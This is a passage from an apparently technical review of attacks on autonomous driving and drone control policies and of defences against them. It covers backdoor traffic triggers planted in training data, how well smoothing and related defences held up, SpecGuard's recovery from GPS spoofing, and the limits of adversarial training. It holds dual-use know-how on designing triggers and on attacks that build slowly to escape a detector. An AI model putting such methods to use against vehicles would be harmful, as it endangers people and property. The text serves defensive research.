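| Medium | 23% | 15% | 100% |
| Hard | 18% | 33% | 100% |

More complicated traffic patterns were less reliable triggers. A pattern that combined a braking car with an overtaking car caused failures in 56 percent of runs on the hard route. The backdoor was selective, since traffic that resembled the trigger without matching it caused failures in at most 13 percent of runs.

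Ordinary testing on the easy route would not have revealed the problem. Three hundred runs without a violation give an upper bound on the violation rate only for the kind of traffic in those runs, and an attacker can arrange traffic that rarely occurs by chance. A falsifier that varies the other vehicles' movements would have a better chance of finding the trigger.

Chen and colleagues tried two existing defences during training. Smoothing the recorded trajectories cut the failure rate for sudden braking from 100 percent to between 21 and 31 percent, but it didn't prevent any of the failures caused by the left turn. A method that limits the influence of unusual training examples left every failure rate at 100 percent.

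### Defences that use the specification

Many defences for drones try only to prevent an immediate crash, which isn't enough to keep a drone within its permitted area. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) fed a drone false GPS signals. An earlier recovery method kept the drone in the air but let it fly out of that area.

SpecGuard is a backup policy trained on 12 mission requirements written in signal temporal logic (STL), two of which have the same formula. The requirements include staying more than 5 metres from obstacles, inside a geofence and within height and speed limits. When a separate detector reports an attack, SpecGuard takes over until the attack ends, estimating the vehicle's state from past data and the sensors that still seem trustworthy. Its training reward is graded by how well the vehicle meets each requirement. When trained with a reward of 1 or 0 per requirement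 instead, the policy broke a requirement in about 25 percent of attack-free missions, compared with none for the graded reward.

In simulated missions under obvious attacks, SpecGuard had a violation rate of 13.5 percent and completed 92.1 percent of missions. Five earlier methods had violation rates of 67 to 79 percent and completed 38 to 46 percent of missions. SpecGuard did almost as well against attacks that built up slowly to avoid detection. None of its failed recoveries caused a collision, while most failures of the earlier methods did. On a real drone and a real ground vehicle, it completed more than 90 percent of missions.

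These results apply to attacks on one sensor at a time, with a detector that notices the attack and identifies the affected sensor. Jiang and colleagues' attacker can alter every sensor, which would leave SpecGuard without a trustworthy one. The 2026 shields don't solve this problem either. The shield for moving targets computes its spare time from reported positions, so if a false reading makes a charger look closer than it is, the shield will intervene too late.

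Training a policy under attack is the most common general defence, and Bai and colleagues built two versions of RAT for this purpose. The protection may not extend to other attacks. Gross and colleagues retrained their taxi for 5,000 runs against the attack on one input that had made it drive on forever. That attack no longer had any effect, but attacking any other input raised the probability of the same failure from 0 to 1.
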